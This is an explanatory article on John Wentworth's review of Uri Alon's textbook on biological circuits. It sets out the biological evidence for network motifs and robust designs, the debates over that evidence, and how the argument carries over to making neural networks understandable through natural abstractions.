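# John Wentworth's review of "Design Principles of Biological Circuits" and the case for understandable neural networks

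## What does the review argue, and what evidence does it take from biology?

*An Introduction to Systems Biology: Design Principles of Biological Circuits* is a textbook by the biologist Uri Alon about how living cells process information. In November 2019 John Wentworth posted *Book Review*, a review of the textbook's second edition, on the forum LessWrong. The review defends the claim that people can understand the internal workings of cells, even though nobody designed cells to be understood. It drew the attention of readers interested in artificial intelligence, because nobody designs the inner workings of modern AI systems either.

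Wentworth researches AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. The AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022) introduces him as an independent researcher who focuses on formalizing abstraction. Alon trained as a theoretical physicist, moved to biology and works at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel. The hosts of the Big Biology podcast episode *The network motifs that run the world* credit him with discovering, in the early 2000s, the recurring wiring patterns that much of the textbook covers.

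The AI systems in question are neural networks, which are long calculations with adjustable numbers called weights. A picture or a stretch of text enters as a list of numbers. Each unit in the first layer multiplies those numbers by its own weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Each layer's outputs feed the next layer, and the last layer's outputs are the network's answer, such as a label for the picture or a probability for each possible next word. Large networks have billions of weights, and no person chooses them individually. Training starts from random values. A program measures how wrong the network's answers are on a batch of examples, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times.

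Engineers write the training procedure, and the procedure finds the solution. They can print out every weight afterward, but the printout has no labels or comments, and one unit may contribute to thousands of unrelated answers. Interpretability researchers try to explain what a trained network computes by examining its insides. Their prospects depend on whether trained networks are human-understandable, meaning that they have a description short and structured enough for a person to grasp and use, or opaque, meaning that they don't. The answer matters to John Wentworth's own research. In *The Plan* (2025), he sets out to resolve enough confusion about agency and abstraction to do interpretability that works and generalizes, and then to search an AI's internal concepts for a good alignment target.

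### The engineer who refused

The review opens with a talk Wentworth heard almost a decade earlier. A synthetic biologist had evolved an electronic circuit with a genetic algorithm. This kind of program scores many candidate designs on a task, keeps the best, makes randomly altered copies of them and starts again. He showed a printout of the winning circuit to a colleague in electrical engineering and asked what it did. The colleague refused to analyze it, "because it was not designed to be understandable by humans."

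The biologist saw this as the root problem of all biology. Evolution connects parts through random mutation and produces a "giant spaghetti tower." Scientists can take an organism apart, catalog the pieces and even simulate the whole thing, but on this view they have no reason to expect any deeper understanding. Wentworth used to argue for this view himself. He changed his mind over the next few years, and he names Alon's book as one major reason.

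Alon wrote the book for students and researchers, and built it around simple circuit elements that recur in cells and tissues. In a passage Wentworth quotes from the introduction, Alon grants that evolution works by random tinkering but argues that it converges "again and again onto a defined set of circuit elements." The book's main message is that biological systems "contain an inherent simplicity." In the Big Biology interview, Alon calls this a belief that physicists carry over from the solar system, where there really is an angle from which things look simple. There was no guarantee that bacteria would have one too. Scientists can't find such an angle unless they look for it, and Alon says of those who look, "sometimes you don't, but sometimes you do."

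Wentworth draws two kinds of evidence from the book. One is statistical: real biological networks repeat a few small patterns far more often than chance would produce. The other concerns function: cells have to keep working in noisy conditions, and for several of their tasks only a few designs manage it. The second kind matters more for his purpose. A network could be wildly non-random and still baffle everyone who studied it, whereas a shortage of workable designs gives biologists a reason to expect the same few, which they can learn once and then recognize. (He leaves out the book's last three chapters; a companion post, *Evolution of Modularity*, covers the final one.)

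### Wiring patterns in a bacterium

The statistical evidence comes mainly from *Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium with about 4,500 proteins. It does not need all of them at once. For example, it makes the proteins for digesting lactose only when lactose is plentiful and glucose is scarce. It controls this switching with about 300 transcription factors, proteins that each sense a condition in the cell and turn certain genes up or down. One factor's activity represents starvation, another's represents DNA damage, and Wentworth suggests thinking of all 300 together as the cell's internal model of its environment.

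Transcription factors also regulate the genes for other transcription factors. If either X or Y is enough to block Z, then Z is plentiful only when X and Y are both scarce, which makes the circuit a NOR gate. In principle, such links can be combined to perform logic of any complexity. Mutations easily create new links between almost any pair of factors, so if the spaghetti picture were right, a map of which factors regulate which should look random.

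Alon tests this by counting network motifs, which are small wiring patterns that occur far more often in a real network than in comparable random ones. His map of *E. coli* has 424 nodes (genes, or groups of genes that the cell switches on and off together) and 519 connections, each running from a regulator to something it regulates.

Start with self-regulation, where a transcription factor acts on its own gene. Scatter 519 arrows over 424 nodes, with every start and every end equally likely. Wherever an arrow starts, it has one chance in 424 of ending on the same node, so the expected number of self-regulating nodes is

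519 × 1/424 ≈ 1.2.

Counts of rare, independent events typically have a standard deviation of about the square root of their average, and here that standard deviation is 1.1. The real network has 40 such loops, about 35 standard deviations above the average for random networks.

The other motif is the feed-forward loop, in which X acts on Z both directly and through Y. It needs three particular arrows: X to Y, Y to Z, and X to Z. There are about 424³ ways to assign nodes to the three roles, and the chance that a random arrow links any given pair in a given direction is about 519/424². The expected count is therefore

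424³ × (519/424²)³ = (519/424)³ ≈ 1.2³ ≈ 1.7,

give or take 1.3. (Without the rounding of 519/424 it comes to 1.8.) The number of nodes has dropped out except through the average number of arrows per node, so a random network ten times the size but equally sparse would contain no more feed-forward loops than this one. *E. coli* has 42.

The same arithmetic weakens another of Wentworth's observations, that the bacterial network has almost no feedback loops apart from self-regulation, though random networks often have them. For a ring of three, X to Y to Z and back to X, the random expectation is only a third of 1.7, or about 0.6, because three assignments of the roles describe the same ring. Finding no three-node rings is therefore about what chance would give, and any contrast has to come from longer loops. Scattering arrows evenly is also an easy baseline to beat, and biologists dispute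 how much the motif counts prove.

What makes the two big surpluses interesting is that Alon can work out from the wiring what each motif is good for.

When a cell makes a protein at a constant rate β and loses it at a rate α per molecule, the protein's level climbs toward β/α and gets halfway there in a time of ln 2/α. Faster production raises the final level but does not shorten that time. A transcription factor that represses its own gene can respond faster, because the gene can start at a very high production rate and drop to a low one once the protein reaches a useful level. If repression begins sharply at a level K, the halfway time is roughly K/2β, so faster production does shorten the response.

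A feed-forward loop can work as a filter. In one version, X switches on Y, and Z needs both X and Y. When X appears, Y takes time to build up. If X vanishes before Y reaches its threshold, Z never switches on, so a brief flicker in the signal has no effect. A lasting signal gets through after a delay, and Z stops as soon as the signal ends. *E. coli* uses this kind of loop to control its genes for digesting the sugar arabinose. If Y represses Z instead, the loop makes a pulse, because X turns Z on and then Y accumulates and turns it off. Each of the three links can activate or repress, so there are eight possible types of feed-forward loop, and two of them make up 80% of the feed-forward loops in the real network.

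The motifs also appear outside bacteria. The networks that control an animal's development share most of them and add others, notably positive feedback, which gives a circuit two stable states and therefore a memory. A cell that has started to become a liver cell needs this memory to stay on that path. Alon reports many of the same patterns in networks of interacting proteins and of nerve cells. Wentworth finds this surprising, especially for nerve cells, and takes it as a hint of "universal principles at work."

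### Designs that survive noise

Molecules in a cell move at random, and the number of copies of any protein fluctuates. A robust design keeps working despite this. Wentworth's second line of evidence is that, for some tasks, the need for robustness rules out most of the obvious designs and leaves a few odd-looking ones, which are the ones cells use.

Kinetic proofreading is the clearest case. A ribosome, which reads RNA and builds proteins, has to pick the right molecule at each step from among many similar wrong ones. The wrong ones also bind, but they fall off sooner. If right and wrong molecules are equally common and bind equally often, but the wrong ones fall off 100 times as fast, about 1% of the bound molecules will be wrong at equilibrium. Waiting longer doesn't lower that share, because new wrong molecules bind as fast as others leave.

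The ribosome has an extra step that seems wasteful but reduces errors. After a molecule binds, a reaction that consumes energy marks it as bound, and then there is a delay before the ribosome continues. Any molecule that falls off during the delay loses its mark and has to start again. About 1% of the marked molecules are wrong when the delay begins. The wrong ones fall off 100 times as fast as the right ones, and no new molecules bind directly in the marked state to replace them. In the ideal case, this second round of sorting is as effective as the first, so the error rate falls to 1% of 1%, or 0.01%.

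The longer a cell waits before the next step, the closer it comes to the ideal, but the more right molecules it loses. Suppose right molecules fall off at a rate of 1 per second, wrong ones at 100 per second, and the next step happens at a rate v. A marked molecule gets through with probability v/(v + 1) if it is right and v/(v + 100) if it is wrong, so the delay improves accuracy by a factor of (v + 100)/(v + 1). With v at 1 per second, the factor is about 50, and half the right molecules get through. At 0.1 per second, the factor rises to 91, close to the limit of 100, but only 9% of the right molecules get through. The rest have to bind and be marked again, which uses more energy.

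The delay and the one-way marking step are both necessary. Without the delay, the wrong molecules would have no time to leave. If the marking reaction ran as easily backward as forward, unbound molecules could enter the marked state directly, and the error rate would return to 1%. Spending energy makes the step one-way. In Alon's analogy, a museum room holds ten Picasso lovers for every visitor who doesn't care for Picasso, because the lovers stay longer. The curator locks the entrance and opens a one-way exit. A few minutes later, most of the lovers are still there and almost everyone else has gone. Several marking steps in a row can reduce the error further. The immune system uses the same method to recognize its targets.

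Signaling poses a different problem. A receptor on the cell's surface detects something outside and has to report it to a messenger molecule inside. But the number of receptors fluctuates. In a simple circuit the receptors activate the messenger and a separate enzyme deactivates it. Let R be the number of receptors, E the amount of enzyme, and k and p the rates at which each receptor activates and each enzyme molecule deactivates. If a is the active share of the messenger, the two processes balance when kR(1 − a) = pEa, which gives

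a = kR/(kR + pE).

The reading depends on R. When the signal is weak, 20% more receptors raise the reading by almost 20%, even though nothing outside the cell has changed.

Many real circuits have a receptor that does both jobs, activating the messenger and also deactivating it, at rates that depend on whether the receptor has caught its signal. This looks self-defeating. But the balance is now kR(1 − a) = pRa, R appears on both sides, and it cancels:

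a = k/(k + p).

The signal still shifts k and p, so the share of messenger that is active still responds to it. The gap to the final value closes at a rate of R(k + p), so 20% more receptors make the messenger settle faster but at the same level. The formula gives only the active share, and the absolute amount of active messenger still grows with the total. Alon shows how to extend the mechanism to cancel that effect too.

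Exact adaptation is the ability to respond to a change and then return to the exact starting baseline, even if the new conditions persist. The usual mechanism is what control engineers call integral feedback. A slowly changing quantity M accumulates the difference between the output X and its target X\*, so that dM/dt = c(X − X\*), and M pushes X down. M can stop changing only when X = X\*, whatever the value of c and however strong the outside signal. In the human body's control of blood glucose, M is the number of insulin-producing beta cells. These cells multiply when glucose is high and die off when it is low, so their number holds steady only when glucose is at about 5 millimoles per liter.

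A skeptic could reply to all these examples that thousands of designs might work besides the one Alon explains. *Book Review* answers this best with its last example, the patterning of embryos. One group of cells releases a chemical, and the amount that reaches each neighboring cell determines its fate. With a simple mechanism, a little too much of the chemical moves the boundary between fates, and the animal gets a large rib with a narrow gap beside it. Researchers ran a brute-force search through the possible parameter values for biologically plausible systems that would put the boundary in the right place even when the amount of the chemical varied. Only a few tiny regions of the parameter space worked, and all of them relied on qualitatively the same mechanism. This is direct evidence that working designs are scarce, at least among the systems the search covered. For proofreading and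 signaling, Wentworth gives weaker evidence by explaining why the simpler alternative fails.

### What Wentworth concludes

Wentworth draws a bold conclusion about cells. He writes that the mere fact that a biological system works robustly "forces the use of a handful of understandable structures." He closes by telling readers inclined to side with the engineer that something people do not yet understand always looks like random noise, so looking like noise is poor evidence that there is nothing to find. However, he never returns to the evolved circuit from the opening story, which he calls "a big, opaque mess."

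The review mentions artificial neural networks only once, when Wentworth recalls that he used to see no reason to expect intelligible structure in "biological organisms, or deep neural networks, or other systems not designed to be understandable." A reader can fairly infer that he had changed his mind about all three. But all the evidence that follows concerns living things, and the pressure his argument relies on most is molecular noise, which a program running on a digital computer does not face in that form.

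## Is the biological evidence as strong as the review makes it?

The argument has to hold for cells before anyone can apply it to neural networks. Readers challenged it in the comments under the review, and Wentworth replied to several of them. Biologists had already been arguing about network motifs for fifteen years.

### What readers objected to

A commenter called Ofer pointed out that a textbook is a biased sample, because researchers include the mechanisms they understand and leave out those nobody understands. The book would look much the same even if some biological mechanisms were far more opaque than others. Ofer doubted that a reader could learn much from it about, for example, the mechanisms in John von Neumann's brain that let him create the field of cellular automata.

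Wentworth called this a natural argument. He replied that until biologists have solved all of biology, there will be systems nobody understands yet, and that this doesn't make them opaque. How much opacity to expect therefore depends on one's prior beliefs. He granted that opaque systems exist and are easy to find among all possible programs, a claim with some theoretical support from cryptography. But he argued that nobody can ever be sure a system is opaque. Understanding a system proves that it isn't, while failing to understand it is only evidence, whose weight depends on who tried, how hard they tried and what incentives they had. He had also judged many systems in several fields to be intractably opaque to humans, and in most cases he had turned out to be wrong. So he took the book as support for expecting little opacity in general, and treated failed attempts to understand a particular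 system as the main evidence about whether it is opaque.

This doesn't remove the bias. Someone could fill a textbook with understood mechanisms whether people could understand 90% of a cell's mechanisms or only 10%, so reading it should barely change anyone's estimate of the share. Wentworth's point about certainty adds to the problem, because if nobody can confirm that a system is opaque, the settled cases will all be successes, however many failures there are. His own record is better evidence because it covers all the systems he had written off, not just those that someone later explained, and he was wrong about most of them. But he doesn't list these systems. The book does establish that evolution can produce mechanisms people understand, which is enough to refute the biologist in the opening story, who saw no reason to expect any.

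A fairer sample would start from traits that scientists choose before they know whether a neat explanation exists. Geneticists do this when they scan whole genomes for variants linked to a trait. The essay *Half dozen of one, six billion of the other* (2015) reports that 180 variants together explained only about 12.5% of the genetic differences in human height, and that no single pathway gives a simple account of the rest. The essay comes from a laboratory that has built small-circuit explanations itself and has come to doubt them. The worm *C. elegans* still grew a rough gut after biologists removed *elt-2*, a gene that had looked like the master switch for building it. Removing *elt-7* as well did far more damage, but a few well-formed gut cells still appeared.

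The essay also gives Rob Phillips's opposing view that many fields look messy until decades of careful work bring order. His group found a single principle that accounts for how transcription factor concentrations control genes in *E. coli*. So far, tidy results have been easier to get in bacteria than in animals.

Another commenter found a bias in the examples themselves. The map of *E. coli* contains only the links that biologists have detected. Loops and complicated connections are harder to detect, so the map probably looks simpler than the cell. *Network Motifs* (2002), which extended motif counting from *E. coli* to many kinds of network, partly answers this objection. Milo, Shen-Orr and colleagues cut the *E. coli* map into pieces of various sizes and found that feed-forward loops made up about the same share of the three-node patterns in the pieces as in the whole, so the surplus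 of these loops doesn't depend on having a complete map. But the test can't correct for links that are missing because they are complicated. This error is most likely to affect the review's remark that feedback loops are rare.

Another objection was that the review conflates two claims: that the parts of living systems have purposes, and that people can understand them. Even someone who thinks cells are a mess should expect purposes, because natural selection tends to keep what is useful. Wentworth had concluded from proofreading and signaling that a design can look wasteful without being so, but the commenter thought this supported only the claim about purposes. Wentworth answered that he had meant the claim about understanding, and that purpose mattered as a precondition for understanding and a possible route to it. Proofreading supports his answer. Once a biologist knows that the delay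 is there to reduce errors, and not just that it has some purpose, a one-way step and a short formula explain the rest.

A reader with a background in reverse engineering had the opposite complaint, that the claim is trivial because a clever person can work out any mechanism with enough effort. Wentworth replied by appealing to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a thing. If the shortest program describing an organism's behavior were too long to fit in a human brain, nobody could understand the organism in that sense. People could print the program as a book, but it couldn't be compressed any further, and its thousands of pages would look like random noise.

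A counting argument shows that this is a real possibility. There are 2ⁿ strings of n binary digits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 digits. So for any n, fewer than one string in a thousand can be produced by such a program. Almost everything that could exist has no short description, so finding that organisms do would be a discovery.

However, a short description doesn't guarantee that people can understand a system. They can fail because its shortest description is too long, or because nobody can find the short description by looking at the system. A pseudorandom number generator, a program whose output looks like noise, may take only a few lines of code, yet Wentworth told Ofer that there is theoretical reason to consider such generators opaque. He admitted he could not yet say what kind of structure separates biological circuits from these generators.

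The last objection concerned the word "spaghetti," which programmers use for code whose parts depend on one another in tangled ways. Such code need not be random, so evidence that a network isn't random doesn't answer the complaint. Motifs describe three or four nodes at a time, and the feed-forward loops on the *E. coli* map contain at most 120 of its 519 links. *Half dozen of one, six billion of the other* points out that disturbing almost anything in a cell tends to change the activity of many genes, often thousands.

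A network with tangled wiring can still have separable parts. The gap genes, which help divide a fly embryo into regions, form a network whose wiring diagram doesn't split into modules. *Modularity, criticality, and evolvability of a developmental gene regulatory network* divides the network by behavior instead and identifies subcircuits that each drive a different aspect of the pattern. The subcircuits share the same wiring but differ in their genes and in how sensitive they are to each link, so the wiring diagram alone would not have revealed them.

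### Do the motif counts survive a fairer comparison?

A few real regulators control many genes each, and two such regulators will share targets by chance. Scattering arrows evenly doesn't account for this. Milo and his coauthors did so by shuffling the real network while keeping each node's number of incoming and outgoing arrows. A program can do this by picking two arrows, say U to V and X to Y, replacing them with U to Y and X to V, and repeating the swap thousands of times.

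Their 1,000 shuffled networks had an average of 7 feed-forward loops, give or take 3, while the real network had 40. They also counted bi-fans, in which two regulators both control the same two targets, and found 203 in the real network and an average of 47, give or take 12, in the shuffled ones. Of the 13 possible three-node patterns and 199 four-node patterns, only these two stood out in *E. coli*, and the same two did in yeast. The fairer baseline quadruples the number of feed-forward loops expected by chance, but most of the surplus remains.

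Konagurthu and Lesk repeated the comparison in *On the origin of distribution patterns of motifs in biological networks* (2008) and found no significant surplus. They agreed that the real network has 40 loops, but their shuffled networks contained 24 on average.

| Random comparison for *E. coli* | Feed-forward loops by chance | Real count | Surplus in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrows scattered evenly | 1.7 ± 1.3 | 42 | 31 |
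| Shuffled by Milo and colleagues | 7 ± 3 | 40 | 10 |
| Shuffled by Konagurthu and Lesk | 24.1 ± 12.3 | 40 | 1.3 |

Both teams kept each node's link counts, so their random averages should match. But Konagurthu and Lesk list 577 links, while the earlier paper lists 519. If the extra links fell evenly across the network, the random average would grow by a factor of about (577/519)³ ≈ 1.4. That would raise it from 7 to about 10, which leaves most of the gap to 24 unexplained. Konagurthu and Lesk checked their result with a second shuffling method and got much the same answer.

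The statistics are also less reliable than they look. *Intrinsic limitations in mainstream methods of identifying network motifs in biology* (2020) reports four runs of the standard swapping method on an *E. coli* network. Across those runs, the estimated probability that the same pattern would appear so often by chance ranged from 0.011 to 10⁻²⁹. The usual calculation assumes that the counts in shuffled networks follow a bell curve, but they often don't.

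Even a solid surplus wouldn't prove that evolution favored a pattern for what it does. In *Comment on "Network Motifs"*, Artzy-Randrup, Fleishman and colleagues (2004) built a toy network by randomly linking 900 nodes on a square grid, with nearby nodes more likely to connect. Although nothing in the procedure favored any pattern, feed-forward loops and bi-fans were both significantly more common than in shuffled versions, because shuffling destroys the clustering. The worm's nerve cells also connect mostly to their neighbors, and they form only 125 feed-forward loops, against 90 expected by chance. Physical closeness may therefore explain the motifs in nerve cells, which Wentworth read as a hint of universal principles. Itzkovitz and Alon (2004) went on to study networks of this kind themselves in *Subgraphs and network motifs in geometric networks*.

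Closeness is a poor explanation for bacteria, as Artzy-Randrup and colleagues acknowledged, because transcription factors don't link to genes by distance. The way a network grows might be a better one. They grew other toy networks by adding nodes that were more likely to attach to well-connected ones. Feed-forward loops were significantly overrepresented when links ran from older nodes to newer ones, but underrepresented when the directions were random. Food webs also have strong motifs of their own, though natural selection doesn't breed them as it breeds bacteria, which suggests that motifs can arise in other ways.

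Other biologists have made similar arguments. Michael Lynch proposed in 2007 that genetic networks can evolve through non-adaptive processes, and Ricard Solé and Sergi Valverde asked in 2006 whether motifs are "spandrels," meaning by-products of evolution. Simulations of gene networks have not settled the matter. *Function does not follow form in gene regulatory circuits* (Payne and Wagner, 2015) surveys this work. In one model it describes, selecting for rhythmic gene activity made bi-fans more common. In another, requiring the network to reproduce the gene activity that specifies a flower's organs had almost no effect on motifs.

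For someone trying to understand a cell, the origin of a pattern matters less than whether it does the same job wherever it occurs. As Konagurthu and Lesk point out, counts of feed-forward loops bear on whether evolution favored them as a type, but can't show whether a particular loop does something important where it sits. That takes experiments, like those on the arabinose genes. Even if Wentworth were wrong about the counts, the mechanisms Alon explains would still be valid.

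### Does the wiring fix the function?

Wentworth's argument would be weakened more if one pattern could do many unrelated jobs, because recognizing the pattern would then tell a biologist little. Ingram, Stumpf and Stark (2006), in *Network motifs*, simulated five variants of the bi-fan with about 30 equations for the molecules involved. With steady inputs and the same reaction rates throughout, one variant passed its two signals through unchanged. Another worked as an AND gate, producing its outputs only when both signals were on, and a third worked as an OR gate. They concluded that the bi-fan has no characteristic behavior.

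The feed-forward loop has the same ambiguity. The filter in the review depends on Z needing both X and Y. If either one is enough, Z switches on as soon as X appears, but when X vanishes, Z stays on until the leftover Y has decayed. The loop then ignores brief gaps in the signal instead of brief flickers. So besides which arrows exist, a biologist has to know whether each link activates or represses, how the inputs combine, and sometimes the rates. That is still a short description for a small motif, but nobody can get it from the map used to count motifs.

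Payne and Wagner examined every possible circuit in a model with three genes. Each gene is either on or off, and its next state depends on the current states of all three. There are eight combinations of states, so each gene needs a table of eight entries and a circuit needs 24. That makes 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, possible circuits, which fall into 104 wiring patterns. In the simplest case, a function is a starting state together with the stable state that the circuit reaches from it. Every pattern could perform at least 12 functions, and the feed-forward loop could perform 64. On average, 89% of the patterns could perform a given simple function.

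These figures are weaker evidence against Alon than they seem. Three genes with no links between them also score 64, because each can stay on or off whatever the others do, so this definition of function is easy to satisfy. The model also has no realistic timing, as its makers acknowledge, so it can't represent delays or faster responses, which are the functions Alon assigns to motifs. Ahnert and Fink (2016), in *Form and function in gene regulatory networks*, reexamined the same 104 patterns using broader measures, such as the variety of repeating cycles a circuit can fall into, and concluded that wiring does determine basic properties of this kind.

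The model is more favorable to Wentworth when circuits must perform several functions. On average, only 42% of the patterns could perform a given pair of functions, and the share fell further for larger combinations. Of all 32,399 functions and combinations in the model, 23% had only one pattern that could perform them.

### Searching every design

An exhaustive search avoids Ofer's objection, because the computer tries every design whether or not anyone understands it. Wentworth gives no numbers for the search on embryos, but researchers have done a similar one for adaptation to a changed signal. In *Defining network topologies that can achieve biochemical adaptation*, Ma, Trusina and colleagues (2009) considered every way to wire up three enzymes, with one receiving the input and another giving the output. There are nine possible links, counting each enzyme's effect on itself, and each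 can activate, repress or be absent, which gives 3⁹ = 19,683 wirings. Discarding those with no path from input to output leaves 16,038, as *Adaptation with transcriptional regulation* explains for a later search of the same space.

The team simulated each of the 16,038 wirings with 10,000 sets of reaction rates, more than 160 million simulations in all. *Discovering adaptation-capable biological network structures using control-theoretic approaches* reports that only 395 wirings, about 2.5%, adapted robustly, and that every one contained at least one of two core designs.

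One core is negative feedback through a buffering element, the family to which the integral feedback in the review belongs. The other is a feed-forward loop whose two paths oppose each other. Let the input A produce both the output C and a second molecule B, and let B destroy C:

dB/dt = k₃A − k₄B, dC/dt = k₁A − k₂BC.

When A jumps, C rises at first because B takes time to build up. At the new balance B equals (k₃/k₄)A, so B has grown in proportion to the input, and

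C = k₁A/(k₂B) = k₁k₄/(k₂k₃).

A cancels, and the output returns to where it started. Learning these two tricks is enough to understand the main idea behind all 395 wirings.

Later work supports the result. *Bayesian model discovery for reverse-engineering biochemical networks from data* used a different search method, which favors simple networks, and recovered 31 of the 395, all from the same two families. *Non-monotonic Response to Monotonic Stimulus* proves a similar result without sampling. If a steady rise in the input makes the output go up and then come back down, the network must contain either negative feedback or a feed-forward loop with opposing paths.

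This is the best biological evidence for Wentworth's claim that robust function forces a few understandable designs. But it covers only one task in very small circuits. A large network may contain dozens of suitable loops, so a biologist still has to find the one responsible for the behavior. Some tasks also allow more designs. Payne and Wagner mention a team that built several distinct three-gene circuits that each turn a chemical gradient into a single stripe. In the review's similar embryo example, only one mechanism survived, in large part because the boundary also had to stay put when the amount of the chemical varied.

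However, adding more requirements may not keep making circuits easier to understand. *A spectrum of modularity in multi-functional gene circuits* (Jiménez, Cotterell et al., 2017) surveyed circuits that can switch between two functions and need all their genes for both. Some were two simpler circuits laid over each other, which a person can learn separately. The rest could not be divided this way, and their two functions emerged from more complex behavior of the whole circuit. So a demanding task can leave very few workable designs without making those designs simple.

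## How did the argument pass from cells to neural networks?

Readers soon connected the review to neural networks. A LessWrong moderator chose it for the forum's curated list, noting that biology was a blind spot for the community, which tended to see it as messy and unprincipled. Alon recommended the review on Twitter as "beautiful and insightful," and the bookseller Abbey's quotes a sentence from it among the praise for the textbook. When the forum reassessed its posts from 2019, one reader nominated Wentworth's review after linking to it many times, often when people were discussing machine-learning transparency. A recurring question in those discussions was whether evolution and neural network training produce understandable, modular algorithms. Another reader wrote that if evolved mechanisms tend to be comprehensible, it becomes easier to imagine making an advanced AI safe by inspecting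 its mind.

These readers relied on an analogy between evolution and training, which both make many small changes and keep what works. That similarity alone doesn't explain why people should be able to understand the results. The genetic algorithm in the review's opening story works the same way, and Wentworth called its product a mess.

### A world that comes in parts

*Evolution of Modularity*, which Wentworth posted the same month, deals with that awkward case. Organisms divide into fairly separate parts at many scales. A piece of one protein can keep its function when biologists fuse it to another protein, and bacteria will follow a different chemical if researchers swap their receptor circuits. Circuits from genetic algorithms usually lack such parts. The post's explanation, taken from Alon's last chapter, is that organisms evolve under modularly varying goals, meaning the task keeps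 changing but is always made of the same subtasks. In simulations by Kashtan and Alon, such goals produced modular circuits and a fixed goal did not.

An animal that moves to a new habitat may have to eat different food while breathing the same air. If its gut and lungs are separate, evolution can change one without harming the other. By contrast, the demands on a ribosome hardly vary, and most of its pieces have no obvious function of their own. Wentworth had seen no quantitative evidence that real environments vary in the way the theory requires, so these examples illustrate the theory without testing it.

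The ribosome also shows that modular and understandable are different things, since people can understand its kinetic proofreading.

The theory doesn't obviously favor neural networks either. Ordinary training keeps one objective throughout, and that condition produced messy designs in the simulations. For the argument to carry over, the variety has to come from the data. A network that predicts text has to handle recipes, chess games and court rulings, which may combine some of the same subtasks in different ways.

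About a year later, Wentworth reviewed his own post and argued more broadly that the world abstracts well, meaning roughly that a short summary of one part is enough for most predictions about the rest. In his view, systems selected to achieve goals in such a world tend to develop a modular structure that mirrors it. Organisms, brains and trained networks should therefore have similar internal divisions, and people who know the environment should be able to understand them. He added that the view still needed a formal theory with testable predictions, for example about how similar the features learned by different systems are.

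In this argument, the pressure toward understandable designs comes from the structure of the environment instead of molecular noise, so it can apply to computer programs too. But because this understanding depends on knowing the environment, a network trained on data that no person understands could be modular and still opaque to everyone.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth calls the wider claim the natural abstraction hypothesis, and in the AXRP interview he splits it into three parts: many kinds of minds that learn or evolve in our world converge on roughly the same concepts, these are mostly the concepts that people use, and they come from information that stays relevant at a distance. For example, a water bottle contains an enormous number of molecules, but six numbers give its position and orientation, and the jostling of its molecules makes no difference to anyone across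 the room.

As evidence, he points out how quickly children learn words. Even if pictures were only 10 by 10 grids of black or white squares, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ of them, or about 10³⁰. A child who thought "apple" might mean any set of pictures would have to see nearly all of them labeled. Real babies need one or two examples, so they must already expect concepts to be of certain kinds. But all babies have human brains, so we can't tell from the example whether these expectations come from the world, in which case an AI might share them, or from the brain, in which case it might not.

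Wentworth also warned that good performance doesn't guarantee readable structure. A network could encrypt its input, compute on what looks like noise, and decrypt the result without giving worse answers. He expects training to avoid such solutions because he thinks it favors ones that still work after small changes to the weights or the data. This adapts the review's robustness argument to software, but here he has no exhaustive search to support it.

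### Two thousand flips of a coin

The hypothesis needs an exact account of what makes a concept natural. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, propose one. A natural latent is a variable that meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once someone knows the variable, the parts of the system carry no further information about each other.
- Redundancy: each part is enough on its own to reveal the variable.

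If someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and gets 700 heads, another 1,000 flips will probably give about 700 too. But once they know that the coin lands heads 70% of the time, the first batch of flips no longer helps predict the second, so the bias satisfies mediation. Either batch alone also gives the bias to within about √(0.7 × 0.3/1000), or 1.4 percentage points, so the bias approximately satisfies redundancy.

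Other variables meet only one condition. Whether a batch came out mostly heads satisfies redundancy, because the two batches nearly always agree on it. If every bias is equally likely at the start, seeing one batch leaves on average only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about whether the other was mostly heads, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Serious doubt remains only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which happens 6% of the time. But mediation fails, because "mostly heads" covers everything from 51% to 100%, so the exact count in the first batch would still help to predict the second. A complete record of the first batch satisfies mediation trivially, because it leaves nothing about that batch to learn, but it fails redundancy, because nobody could reconstruct the exact sequence from the second batch.

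Meeting both conditions guarantees that one mind can translate a concept from another's terms. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the flips but think about them differently. Whatever variable Bob uses to explain the connection between the two batches must contain all the information they share. If Alice's variable is a natural latent, either batch reveals it, so it is part of that shared information and can be computed from Bob's variable. Only natural latents give her this guarantee, because Bob's variable could be the whole first batch or the whole second batch, and Alice's would have to be recoverable from each.

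The temperature of a gas works like the coin's bias. An observer can measure it from any sizable chunk of the gas, and once it is known, distant chunks carry almost no further information about each other. Even a very alien intelligence would therefore have a reason to use the concept of temperature.

The guarantee holds only if both minds make the same predictions, divide the world into the same parts and fully explain how those parts are related. Some systems have no natural latent. A translation can also exist without anyone being able to find it, since Bob could store the coin's bias in encrypted form and still meet every condition. Wentworth and Lorell offer only an intuition for why trained networks might use natural latents. A system with little internal bandwidth should tend to keep the smallest variable that is sufficient for its task, and one that can't rely on any single input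 should track information that many inputs repeat.

### When a mess means the wrong units

Wentworth mentions Alon's book again in *The Plan − 2023 Version*, one of his yearly posts explaining his research. The obstacle he describes there is polysemanticity, in which one unit of a network responds to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit in an image-recognition network that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a unit with five meanings feeds into another with five, the connection between them mixes 25 possible relationships.

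Many people think that something like this is unavoidable because the world is complicated at every scale. Wentworth gives four reasons for rejecting this view:

- An approximate description is good enough for practical purposes, provided it doesn't break down completely in some situations.
- Some mathematical definitions never break down. An engineer can make a device's radio leakage uncorrelated with its internal signals, and a spy may still recover them with subtler statistics. If the leakage has zero mutual information with the signals, no method will work.
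- Chaos wipes out most of the detail in many physical systems, leaving a few quantities, such as energy, for any mind to track.
- Biology also looked hopeless until researchers found the kind of order that Alon's book describes.

Wentworth argues that neural networks look messy because researchers have picked the wrong units. They treat single neurons, or certain combinations of them, as the carriers of meaning because these are easy to measure. He compares this to forcing a system into a decision tree, finding that the tree has to be gigantic, and concluding that the system is hopelessly complex. For example, checking whether x is greater than y takes one comparison, but a tree that can only compare x or y with fixed numbers has to approximate the diagonal boundary with a staircase, which needs more steps for every gain in accuracy.

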